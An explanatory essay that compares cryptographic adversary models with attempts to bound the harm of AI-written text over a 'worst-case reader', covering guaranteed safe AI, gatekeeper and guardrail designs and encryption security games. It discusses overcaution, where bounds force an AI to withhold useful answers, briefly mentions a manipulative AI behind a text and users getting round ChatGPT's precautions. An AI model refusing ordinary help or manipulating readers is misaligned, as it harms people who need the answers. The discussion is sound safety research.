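# Worst-case attackers in cryptography and worst-case readers of AI text

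## What are adversary models and worst-case readers?

Cryptography is the study of how to protect information from people who want to read, forge or alter it. Cryptographers seldom know who those people are, so they write down an adversary model, which specifies what an attacker can see, do and compute, and what counts as the attacker winning. They then try to prove that no attacker who fits the model can win. Some AI safety researchers want similar proofs for AI systems. When the system produces text, the proof has to hold for the worst-case reader, who is the reader, out of all those the adversary model allows, whose response to a given text does the most harm.

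A hospital encrypts a patient's blood test result with a good modern cipher and sends it over the internet. Anyone along the route can copy the encrypted message, but cryptographers can argue that no eavesdropper with a realistic amount of computing power will learn the result from it. Their argument relies on mathematical assumptions that many people have tried to break. Later the patient asks an AI system about a headache and gets a sensible paragraph that names a common painkiller, gives the maximum daily dose and explains when to see a doctor. Nobody can show that this paragraph is safe for every possible reader. One reader might have a damaged liver without knowing it, another might mistake the daily maximum for a single dose, and another might want the figure in order to exceed it.

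AI text lacks the kind of guarantee that an encrypted message has, even though the encrypted message travels among enemies and the AI text goes mostly to people who want to get better.

### What an adversary model states

The model for the hospital's message specifies the attacker's access, its powers, and what counts as winning. The eavesdropper sees every encrypted message that passes, and in a stricter model can also get the hospital's system to encrypt messages the eavesdropper chooses. Most models allow any computation that finishes in a feasible time. They differ on whether the attacker only listens or also alters and injects traffic, and on whether the attacker must fix a plan in advance or can adapt along the way. The eavesdropper wins by learning something about the test result that a guess would not have supplied, which cryptographers make precise with a game and a quantity called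 advantage. The model does not cover a thief who steals the patient's phone and reads the result off the screen, so the proof does not apply to that theft.

"For every attacker" is then a quantifier over a defined set. Write 𝒜 for the set of attackers that the model allows and ε for some very small number. The claim is:

for every attacker A in 𝒜, success(A) ≤ ε

The designer fixes and publishes the cipher before the attacker chooses a method, so the claim covers attackers who build their whole method around that cipher. If even one attacker in 𝒜 does better than ε, the claim is false, however rare such attackers are. A test with hired attackers supports only the much weaker claim that those attackers did not break it.

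### Guaranteed safe AI and its model of people

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI worry about the gap between a test, which covers some cases, and a claim about all cases. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave that name to a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI's outputs against a safety specification, relative to a world model. They point out that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day.

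The world model is a mathematical description of how each action the AI might take would affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides the guarantee, which may be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of AI policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

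Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a case nearly the same as the painkiller paragraph, that of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They use it as an example of a specification that is hard to write. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

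An appendix to the paper offers a starting definition, under which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level for that situation and some alternative event would have caused a better one. Under this definition, whether the paragraph does harm varies by reader. If a reader takes a day's maximum dose at once, the outcome is far below the default and providing no text would have led to a better one, so the text did harm. The same text might help the next reader cure a headache. Harm therefore depends on both the text and the reader, so a world model must include people to assess it at all.

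Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they remark that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest using a nondeterministic human model, which gives a set of possible behaviours for a person without assigning them probabilities, and requiring safety for each behaviour. "Nondeterministic" has its meaning from automata theory here and does not mean "random", though an individual behaviour in the set may involve chance.

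Suppose the set for one patient contains four behaviours: follow the paragraph, take the whole day's maximum at once, take the tablets on top of a cold remedy that contains the same drug, or give them to a child. A probabilistic model might give the single large dose a probability of one in ten thousand, and a verifier that looked at average harm might accept the paragraph. Under the nondeterministic model, the verifier checks all four behaviours and rejects the paragraph if any of them breaks the specification. With several patients, it must check every behaviour profile, meaning every way to assign each patient one behaviour from the set. Ten patients with four behaviours each produce 1,048,576 profiles.

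A verifier need not go through them one at a time. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, proposed an adversarial search for the worst way of filling in whatever the model leaves open. When the open variable is what a person does with a text, that search is a hunt for the worst-case reader. In symbols, with t for the text and R for the reader class, the set of possible readers over which the harm bound is required to hold:

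for every reader r in R, harm(t, r) ≤ ε

This has the same form as the cryptographer's claim and the same advantage, that nobody has to guess how many readers are careless or malicious. But its usefulness depends on what R includes. If R includes every response a human being could have, the bound is vacuous, meaning that either it rules nothing out or only silence can satisfy it. If R includes only sensible responses, the guarantee protects only sensible people, who needed it least. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of what to include to whoever builds the world model.

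Their worked examples illustrate this point, though they are only short sketches and shouldn't be given too much weight. For an AI that translates computer code from one language to another, they include in the world model the threat models for security, "what the attacker can/cannot do", which amount to an adversary model. For an AI that diagnoses disease and gives medical advice, they list the human body and environmental factors. That world model covers the patient's physiology but includes no one who reads the advice.

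### Three people called "the reader"

The term "worst-case reader" covers people in different positions. A misuser reads in order to hurt someone, like a poisoner who looks up a dose. A victim is harmed by the text itself, through a false statement, a misreading or persuasion. A carrier means no harm and may suffer none, but passes harm on to others, like a grandparent who gives a child the adult dose or someone who reposts the advice without its warning. The roles can overlap, since a person who looks up a dose with self-harm in mind is both a misuser and a victim.

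Only the misuser corresponds to the attacker in cryptography. The misuser has a goal and chooses what to do after seeing the text, and it makes sense to ask what they know and what resources they have. The victim corresponds to the system under attack. The attacker is then whoever is behind the text, which could be a manipulative AI or a person steering one. If the victim simply misreads an honest paragraph, there is no attacker. The carrier is also part of the system under attack and spreads the damage, much as an infected computer passes a virus to another machine without its user intending it.

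A cryptographic proof covers every attacker but holds the honest parties fixed. It assumes that the patient's phone runs the decryption program as written and keeps the key secret. No cryptographer tries to prove the hospital's message confidential for every possible recipient, because one possible recipient posts the decrypted message online. A bound over all readers attempts something similar, since it lets the victims and the carriers vary along with the misusers. Engineers cannot specify a human being as they specify a phone.

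The worst-case misuser is the most capable reader in the class, so limiting the class to readers with less skill or money makes it safer. Those limits don't exclude the worst-case victim, who is the most fragile or credulous reader. Defending a restricted reader class with evidence therefore requires different evidence for each role.

### The dispute over models, and what the programme chose to build

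The critic Andrew Dickson objected to guaranteed safe AI as a whole because proofs are about symbols, so any guarantee will apply to a simplified and uncertain model of the world rather than the world itself. Dickson thought chatbots were an especially bad case, because their makers cannot tell whether a recipient will post a reply, put it in a speech or send it to a stranger, and so cannot tell whose mind to model. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), answered that a model can be wrong in detail and still support a guarantee if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Ammann argued that one could guarantee that a virus will not infect people without simulating a body, by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting anything that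 might let it into a cell. Ammann accepts that this check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The nondeterministic human model is an overapproximation of the same kind, so its value depends on how much useful text it would reject. A commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any manipulative message shorter than N bits, letting the AI output one bit per use, and stopping after N uses. That commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. Even with a good value, a one-bit answer could not contain a paragraph of medical advice. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where the group drafted the original proposal, called it "risible" to claim that approximations could be sound without being vacuous.

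Ammann concedes in the post that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising route to safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. Ammann also grants that the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, when the differences between them do not average out. A worst-case reader is an individual whose differences do not average out. Ammann and the critics still disagree mostly about how far the method can extend to physical systems.

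Dalrymple founded the Safeguarded AI programme on these ideas, but it has since changed course. It is part of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page. In its first thesis, the programme aimed to show that a "gatekeeper" could check autonomous AI systems in work such as balancing electricity grids. The second version, in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), widens the planned verification tools to cover software and hardware as well as cyber-physical systems (machinery under software control), and puts cybersecurity first among the uses. Its long list of possible applications includes cryptographic libraries, medical devices and vaccine supply chains, but not chatbots or advice to the public.

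Dalrymple had already asked for applications that science understands and can predict in principle, which open-ended conversation is not, so the change was not a retreat from modelling readers. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the change to general-purpose models improving so fast that the programme no longer needed to train special ones. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Still, the programme now begins in a field that already has adversary models. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, commented under Ammann's post that security needs a model of the adversary, and that proofs about the software are enough if the adversary can attack only through the digital channels that the designers built.

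## Why does a bound over all readers exclude useful text?

A reader is a function that specifies what a person does next after each text the system could produce, with silence counted as the empty text. The widest possible reader class, R, contains every such function, including pairs of readers who respond alike to every text but one. Harm runs from 0, for an act that hurts nobody, to 1, for the worst act anyone could commit.

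With R this wide, no text satisfies the bound harm(t, r) ≤ ε for every r in R, unless ε is 1. To see why, pick any text t and consider a reader who commits the worst act on seeing exactly t, down to the last comma, and does something harmless on seeing anything else. This reader is a function from texts to actions and so belongs to R. Therefore:

for every text t, the maximum of harm(t, r) over all r in R is 1

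The argument doesn't depend on what t means, so it applies to a bus timetable as much as to a recipe for poison. It also applies to giving no reply, because some reader in R responds to that by committing the worst act.

It seems unfair to blame a silent system for that. The natural repair is to subtract whatever harm the same reader would have done anyway:

increase(t, r) = harm(t, r) − harm(silence, r)

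Silence is the baseline, so it increases harm by 0 for every reader. For any other text, the set of all readers includes one who does harm 1 after reading exactly that text and harm 0 after silence, so the worst-case increase is 1. Any limit below 1 therefore permits only silence. If another text were the baseline, only that text would be permitted.

Three outputs and three readers are enough to show both results. Each reader commits the worst act on one output and is harmless otherwise.

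| Output | Harm by reader triggered by silence | Harm by reader triggered by the painkiller paragraph | Harm by reader triggered by the poison recipe | Worst-case harm | Worst-case increase over silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Painkiller paragraph | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poison recipe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paragraph and the recipe get the same scores, so neither bound helps in choosing between them. The reader triggered by silence could be a patient who gets no answer and guesses the wrong dose. The paragraph would save that patient, which counts as an increase in harm of −1, but the maximum depends only on the worst-affected reader.

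In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose bringing methods from control engineering to AI dialogue. They remark that if avoiding failures were all that mattered, people could leave the system switched off. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design that uses silence as its baseline but still gives answers. The AI answers questions with probabilities, and a guardrail screens its answers. The designers choose a harmful event, and the guardrail compares the estimated chance of that event if the system releases an answer with the chance if it abstains. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by a set threshold or more. For example, doubling a chance of one in ten thousand raises the log-odds by about 0.69. The guardrail can let answers through because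 it relies on one predictor's estimate instead of taking a maximum over all conceivable readers. Bengio and colleagues also state that the comparison assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risks. Abstaining carries such risks for a patient with a headache and a full bottle of tablets.

### False, loose and vacuous bounds

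If R contains every function, the claim that the painkiller paragraph does at most 0.01 harm to any reader is false, because the table has a counterexample. The claim that it does at most 1 is true but vacuous, since the scale stops at 1. The bound on increase over silence is also vacuous, because only silence can meet it.

A loose bound is much more useful than a vacuous one. Suppose the paragraph's true chance of causing harm is one in ten thousand, and a verifier can prove only that it is below one in a hundred. The verifier overstates the risk a hundredfold, but if the highest acceptable risk is one in fifty, it still passes the paragraph and can still reject the poison recipe. Engineers often work with loose bounds. Every conservative method overstates some risks, so to show that worst-case guarantees fail for text, a critic has to show that the bounds are vacuous.

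### Fixing the reader before the wording

In the proof, the reader is chosen after the text is known. A system could try to reverse that order by publishing a rule for picking its words at random, letting an adversary choose the reader, and then drawing the words.

Randomness does help in some contests of this kind. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, by Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, studies algorithms that must answer each request before they see the next. One example is managing a cache, a small fast memory with room for K pages of data, where the algorithm must choose which page to discard when a new one arrives. With any deterministic rule, requested pages can be missing from the cache K times as often as with the best choices in hindsight, because an adversary can predict which page the rule will discard and request it next. A randomised rule does far better against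 an oblivious adversary, who knows the rule but must write down every request before the algorithm makes its random choices. With room for 100 pages, the ratio drops from 100 to about 5.

An adaptive adversary makes each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers. The strongest version also answers the requests itself, but only at the end, with full hindsight. Ben-David and colleagues proved that randomness doesn't help against this version, because for any randomised algorithm, some deterministic algorithm has the same guarantee.

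Suppose the painkiller paragraph has thirty places where either of two phrasings would do, which gives about a billion versions. If the adversary must choose the reader before the system draws a version at random, the reader in the proof, who reacts to a single exact string, does harm with a probability of about one in a billion.

But R also contains a reader who commits the worst act on seeing any text that names a maximum dose, and all billion versions name one. The same problem arises for any system that stays silent with probability q and otherwise outputs any text, chosen at random or not. For a reader who is harmless after silence and commits the worst act after any text, the expected increase is 1 − q. To keep that below 0.01, the system has to stay silent more than 99 times in 100.

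The oblivious adversary in the cache problem never sees the coin tosses, but a reader sees the system's words before acting. The system can keep its exact wording unpredictable, but it still has to tell a patient the dose they asked for.

### Leaving out the unrealistic readers

A bound over all readers includes readers who would commit the worst act because of a comma. Nearly everyone must be unlike that, but excluding those readers changes the claim to one about a smaller class R, and whoever excludes a reader needs a reason. The same is true if the human model is nondeterministic.

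Designers of self-driving cars faced this problem with other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it later. A car surrounded by others has no such action, because it cannot stop one of them from driving into it. Their substitute, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, requires a car never to cause an accident and to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They base reasonable care on tort law and want regulators to help set the parameters. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that computes every area other road users could reach without behaving in a way that would make them solely responsible for a crash.

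The same exclusion would work badly for readers. It would remove the poisoner, who is responsible for the poisoning, and the remaining guarantee would mainly be about who is at fault, not how much harm happens. Drivers can accept such a guarantee because they know from traffic law what to expect from each other. There are no comparable rules for how people read a paragraph about painkillers, and a harm bound is supposed to cover readers who misuse the text.

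Bajcsy and Fisac make the restriction an explicit setting. Their "predictive action bound" is the set of things a person might do next, given what the AI knows. It can include every possible human action, or designers can narrow it. An interaction counts as safe if the AI can avoid failure whatever the person does within the set. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave, so it should specify a microwave-safe bowl. That correction helps only if the set excludes using a metal bowl anyway. A set of every possible human action includes that, so by this standard the corrected instruction is no safer than the original.

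They suggest that designers might exclude reckless behaviour, such as a harmful act by someone who knows the consequences. That would again exclude the poisoner, as well as anyone who deliberately takes an overdose. They also suggest asking a language model for varied hypothetical human responses to help construct the set. Such a sample could reveal dangerous readers that a designer had overlooked, but it could not show that there are no others.

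### Weighting theories about readers by evidence

A designer could let data decide which possibilities to take seriously instead of choosing them by hand. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on harm this way. It considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the theories vote on whether an action is dangerous, the right one may be outvoted. The most pessimistic theory's estimate is always at least as high as the true risk, but relying on it lets a single far-fetched theory block every action. The paper therefore gives each theory a prior weight and uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of theories that predict the data well.

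Their main bound for data that may change over time works as follows. Rank the theories by current weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Then take the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives, and reject the action if that figure exceeds a threshold. Write w for the prior weight of the true theory and δ for the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. If α < δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step:

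P(harm, given the true theory) ≤ maximum over kept theories of P(harm, given that theory)

The proof uses a fact about Bayesian updating. The weight on the true theory can fall, but the chance that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. A theory with at least that much weight always stays in the kept set, and the maximum over a set that contains the true theory is at least the true value.

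To apply the bound to a paragraph about a drug that nobody has asked about before, suppose there are two theories of how people will respond. Under the harmless theory, which has a prior weight of 0.999, the paragraph hurts one reader in ten thousand. Under the trigger theory, which has a prior weight of 0.001, everyone who reads it commits the worst act. The two theories make the same predictions about every text that anyone has read so far, so existing data can't change the ratio between their weights.

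A designer who tolerates a 5% chance of failure and wants protection even if the trigger theory is true needs α below 0.00005. The trigger theory then stays in the kept set, the estimated probability of harm is 1, and the system rejects the paragraph. If α is 0.01, the trigger theory drops out and the system accepts the paragraph, but the guarantee holds only if the harmless theory is true. Together with the prior, α determines which readers the bound covers, so choosing α is again a choice of reader class, though a more gradual one.

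Even so, this method works better than randomising the wording or excluding readers by hand. The weights add up to 1, so if each of a billion wordings has its own trigger theory, most of those theories must have tiny weights, and a moderate α excludes them. Theories about a whole topic can have more weight, but data can refute them. If thousands of people have read about painkiller doses without committing the worst act, we can reject the theory that reading about doses makes everyone commit it.

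New topics and rare harms are harder. If a text harms one reader in a thousand, there is still about a 37% chance that none of a thousand readers will be harmed, so a thousand unharmed readers are weak evidence that the text is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to proving self-driving cars safe by mileage. Checking for one death per billion hours would take about thirty billion miles of driving, and testers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. With text, someone would also have to find out what the readers did afterwards, possibly years later.

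The bound also needs the true theory to have nonzero prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with the example of a fair coin. Only two theories have any prior weight, that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses come in, the evidence swings between the two forever, and each repeatedly comes close to certainty. A prior over readers that assigns no weight to the grandparent who gives the tablets to a child has the same defect, and more data may not fix it.

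The bound holds for every kept theory, which is weaker than holding for every reader. When the system doesn't know who is asking, a theory's probability of harm is an average over everyone who might be. A risk of one in ten thousand may mean that one identifiable kind of patient is almost certain to be harmed. This averaging helps let useful text through, but it means the bound doesn't cover the worst-case reader. Designers could instead use a set of probability distributions over reader populations, but they would have to justify what the set leaves out.

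Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls on a simulated ten-armed slot machine, which explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. A simpler version of their bound can become vacuous because it divides by δ × w. If δ is 0.05 and w is 0.001, a theory with weight 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.1 raises the upper limit on the probability of harm to 2.

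They list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still class harmless actions as harmful. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an alternative to rejection, in which an agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty signals risk. This guarantees that the agent's own policy will not trigger any given event with a short enough description before a mentor does. For the patient, the mentor might be a pharmacist. The pharmacist's answer would probably be better than silence, but it would fail a bound over all readers just as the system's would.

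### What limits a bridge load

None of this is an argument against worst-case engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model conservatively overapproximate the relevant effects where feasible. Bridge engineers can do this by assuming that the heaviest trucks stand nose to tail in every lane. That may never happen, but only so many trucks fit on a bridge, so the total load is finite and a builder can buy enough steel to carry it. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

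Robots can use the same method around people. Suppose nobody in a factory can move faster than ten metres per second and a robot arm needs a fifth of a second to stop. If the arm moves only when everyone is more than two metres outside its reach, it will stop before anyone reaches it. The designer doesn't need to know why people walk where they do. Bajcsy and Fisac describe how analyses of aircraft collisions likewise rely on limits to each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. But they add that rigidly assuming the worst about people often makes machines overcautious, even in ordinary situations.

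These sets also grow with time. A person who can cover two metres in a fifth of a second can cover a hundred in ten seconds, which is longer than most factory floors. The guarantees for self-driving cars therefore cover only the next second or two, and the car keeps recalculating them. But a reader may act on a paragraph months after the conversation ended.

Physics also limits what readers' bodies can do, but the proof needs only one very harmful act that a person is able to commit, and a person with a bottle of tablets can already commit one. A limit on which texts lead to which acts would help, but physics doesn't provide one. The output of a function from texts to actions can change from harmless to catastrophic when one comma changes, whereas a beam bends only slightly more under a slightly heavier truck.

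Real people are more predictable than a worst-case reader. They can use only what they know or can work out, many harmful projects take skill and money, and most people aren't harmed by reading a paragraph about headaches. Each of these claims might justify a smaller R, but each needs evidence about human beings. Dalrymple and colleagues place a guarantee that holds in all possible worlds at the top of their scale of world models. They think engineers may want that level of rigour for sensors, but they say it will not be available for social phenomena.

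## How can encryption resist every attacker and still be useful?

A cryptographic guarantee can cover a class of attackers as broad as the class of all readers and still be meaningful. The one-time pad is secure against every function from encrypted messages to actions, even with unlimited computing power, and honest users still receive every message in full. So covering every possible reader cannot be the only thing that makes a harm bound for AI text meaningless.

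### Secrecy without any limit on computing

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon considered an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He also assumed that the enemy knows everything about the cipher except the key, because enemies tend to find out eventually how a cipher works.

Suppose the hospital's blood test has two possible results, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The hospital and the patient tossed a fair coin in private beforehand, and both wrote down the outcome as a key, 0 or 1. If the key is 0, the hospital sends the result as it stands. If the key is 1, it sends the opposite digit. The digit it sends is the ciphertext, and the patient uses the key to undo the change. Shannon gave the same scheme for a message that can only be yes or no. If an eavesdropper knows that one patient in ten tests positive, the probabilities are:

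| Result | Key | Ciphertext | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Positive (1) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Negative (0) | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Negative (0) | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

An eavesdropper who intercepts a 1 knows that the top or bottom row applies. The chance of a positive result is therefore 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or one in ten, the same as before the interception. Intercepting a 0 gives the same answer. A faster computer doesn't help, because this calculation already uses all the information the eavesdropper has.

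Shannon called this property perfect secrecy. Seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probabilities the enemy had already given to the possible messages. Shannon proved that a cipher has perfect secrecy exactly when, for any ciphertext, every message is equally likely to produce it. That is why the coin has to be fair. If it gave 0 six times in ten, an intercepted 1 would raise the chance of a positive result from 10% to about 14%.

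A longer message needs one random key letter for each of its letters. A five-letter word has 11,881,376 possible keys, and an enemy who tries them all gets every five-letter string once, so the search reveals only the length. A Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, has only 26 keys. Shannon worked through an English example in which the enemy learned nothing new from the first intercepted letter, but five letters left only one plausible reading.

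The enemies in Shannon's class include an eavesdropper who commits the worst possible act on seeing a 1 and does no harm on seeing a 0. Under the one-time pad, this person will still commit the act half the time. The pad guarantees only that the act is as likely when the patient's result is negative as when it is positive. Cryptographers therefore ask whether the eavesdropper's behaviour depends on the message. If they had to bound all the harm that anyone might do after seeing a ciphertext, their bound would be as vacuous as the one for AI text.

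Perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. With fewer keys, an enemy who intercepted a ciphertext could rule out at least one message, because no key would turn that message into that ciphertext. The hospital also cannot use a key twice. If it encrypts two patients' results with the same coin toss, matching ciphertexts reveal that the results match. To send a terabyte of scans, it must first deliver a terabyte of random key in secret. Shannon thought such systems suited the highest levels of military command, or cases where only a few messages are possible.

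Cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power so that honest users can manage with short keys. The one-time pad was already both secure and useful before anyone made this assumption.

### The left-or-right game

An enemy with unlimited computing power could decrypt a long message encrypted with a 128-bit key by trying every key until sensible text came out. Security for short keys therefore has to be defined by what attackers can feasibly do. Goldwasser and Micali gave the first rigorous definition of this kind in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). They pointed out that a cipher can be hard to reverse as a whole and still leak part of the message. For example, when people play cards over the telephone, a player can spoil the game by working out just the colour of a hidden card.

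Bellare and Rogaway, in *Symmetric Encryption*, describe a test that rules out partial leaks as well. It is a game between an attacker and what amounts to a referee:

1. The referee generates a random key, tosses a coin to choose "left" or "right", and keeps both secret.
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, one marked left and the other right.
3. The referee encrypts the message on the side that the coin chose and returns the ciphertext.
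4. The attacker submits more pairs, choosing each one in the light of the ciphertexts so far. The referee always encrypts the same side.
5. The attacker guesses which side it was.

The attacker's advantage is how much better it does than a coin toss, on a scale where 1 means that it is always right:

advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1

An attacker who guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one who is right 51% of the time has advantage 0.02.

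Any cipher that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext fails this test completely. The attacker submits "positive" on the left and "negative" on the right, then submits "negative" on both sides. If the two ciphertexts match, the referee is encrypting the right-hand messages. At the hospital, an eavesdropper could likewise see which patients share a result without decrypting anything. Secure encryption therefore uses fresh randomness or a counter for every message.

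The rules require messages of equal length, like "positive" and "negative", because ciphers generally don't hide how long a message is. If the hospital sends two pages with bad news and one page with good news, an eavesdropper can learn the result without winning the game. The eavesdropper also learns that the hospital sent something. Shannon suggested hiding this by sending an encrypted blank when there is no message.

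An attacker who could do more serious damage than telling left from right could also win this game. Suppose an attacker can recover a random message of m bits from its ciphertext with probability p. To win the game, it submits two random messages, decrypts what comes back and checks whether the result is the right-hand one. Bellare and Rogaway show that this gives an advantage of at least p − 2^−m. Goldwasser and Micali proved a more general result for their own version of the test. If no feasible attacker can find two messages whose ciphertexts it can tell apart, then no feasible attacker can use a ciphertext to work out any fact about the message, so the designer doesn't have to list the facts that matter.

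Since an attacker can always get lucky and guess a short key, its advantage can't be exactly 0. Cryptographers ask instead that it be negligible as the security parameter n grows. The security parameter is a number, such as the key length, that a designer raises to make attacks much harder at little cost to honest users. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the usual definition. A function μ is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p,

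μ(n) < 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n

The function 2^−n is negligible and 1/n^10 is not, although both are tiny when n is 128. Doubling n to 256 divides 1/n^10 by only 1,024, but it divides 2^−n by 2^128. A negligible chance of success also stays negligible when a feasible attacker repeats the attack, because feasible attackers in this theory run for a time at most polynomial in n and so can make only polynomially many tries. If each try succeeded with probability 1/n^10, an attacker who made n^10 tries would probably succeed.

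"Sufficiently large" doesn't much help a hospital choose a key length. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, therefore measure a cipher's security by the highest advantage any attacker can reach with a given running time, number of queries and amount of data.

A simple case is an attacker who can test 2^80 keys when the cipher has 2^128. The chance that the right key is among those tested is:

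2^80 / 2^128 = 2^−48

An attacker who makes 2^80 guesses at a 128-bit key has about a one in 280 trillion chance of finding it. A million machines that each tested a billion keys a second would take about 38 years to make that many guesses. The same number of guesses would be certain to find an 80-bit key. But this calculation covers only attackers who guess keys, and security against every attacker must also cover people with cleverer methods that no cryptographer has thought of.

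### Turning an attacker into a solver

Cryptographers deal with unknown attack methods by using a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack into a way to solve some other problem. If nobody can solve that problem, no attack can succeed.

For many ciphers, the other problem is to tell a pseudorandom function from a truly random one. A sealed box that takes in a number and returns a number might contain a truly random function, which picks each answer by chance but repeats it if the same number comes in again. Or it might contain a function F that computes its answers from a short secret key K. F is pseudorandom if no feasible test can tell which kind of function is in the box, except with negligible advantage. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, one that is easy to compute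 but hard to reverse. They also showed, as Goldreich (2003) notes, that pseudorandom functions are enough to build secure encryption with a shared key.

A simple version works on messages as long as F's output. To encrypt a message M, the sender picks a fresh random number x and uses F_K(x) as if it were a one-time pad:

ciphertext = (x, F_K(x) ⊕ M)

The symbol ⊕ means that each 1 in F_K(x) flips the corresponding bit of M. The receiver reads x, computes F_K(x) with the shared key and flips the same bits back. The sender and receiver can use one short key for many messages, because every new x produces a new pad.

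Now suppose that an attacker A plays the left-or-right game against this cipher and has advantage a. A solver B has a sealed box and wants to know what is inside. B can use A to find out, without understanding how A works:

1. B tosses a coin to choose left or right, and then acts as the referee for A.
2. Whenever A submits a pair of messages, B picks a random x and puts it into the box. B uses the box's answer as the pad for the message on the chosen side, and gives A the result.
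3. When A guesses a side, B compares the guess with the coin. If A is right, B declares that the box is pseudorandom. If A is wrong, B declares that it is truly random.

If the box contains F_K, A is playing the real game, so it is right with probability 1/2 + a/2. If the box is truly random, each answer is a fresh one-time pad unless some x repeats. If no x repeats, A is right exactly half the time, whatever its method or computing power. So if c is the probability that some x repeats, A is right with probability at most 1/2 + c/2.

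B's own advantage is the difference between how often it declares "pseudorandom" in the two cases, which is at least (a − c)/2. Rearranging gives:

a ≤ 2 × (B's advantage) + c

B does little work beyond running A. So if no feasible solver can recognise F, and repeats are rare, every feasible attacker has a small advantage. The lecture notes *CPA secure encryption and pseudo random functions* explain that if x is λ bits long, a sender who encrypts far fewer than 2^(λ/2) messages can expect to avoid repeats.

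Bellare and Rogaway calculate the guarantee for a terabyte of data, or 2^36 blocks, encrypted with a similar scheme called randomised counter mode. The scheme uses AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 128 bits. An attacker with advantage δ against the scheme would yield an attack on AES itself with an advantage of at least δ − 2^−56. The subtracted term grows with the square of the amount of data, so the proof guarantees nothing after 2^64 blocks. The factor of 2 in the inequality barely weakens the guarantee, but Bellare and colleagues warn that a reduction with heavy losses forces designers to use a larger security parameter, which makes the cipher slower.

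The proof covers secrecy against an attacker who listens and can have chosen messages encrypted, but it does not cover tampering. Someone who flips one bit in the second part of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, and could turn a positive result into a negative one without learning what the message says. Bellare and colleagues also define a stronger game, in which the attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted, and report that simple attacks then defeat all three encryption modes they analyse.

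### What a simulator can fake

Goldwasser and Micali also stated the goal of encryption another way. An attacker should not be able to feasibly compute anything about a message from its ciphertext that they couldn't have computed without it.

They made this precise by comparing two guessing games. In the first, the attacker knows how common each message is but sees no ciphertext, and has to guess some fact about the message. The best strategy is to guess the most common value, so an attacker who always guesses "negative" is right about nine patients in ten. In the second, the attacker sees the ciphertext and may choose which fact to guess. The cipher is secure if seeing the ciphertext improves the attacker's success by no more than a negligible amount.

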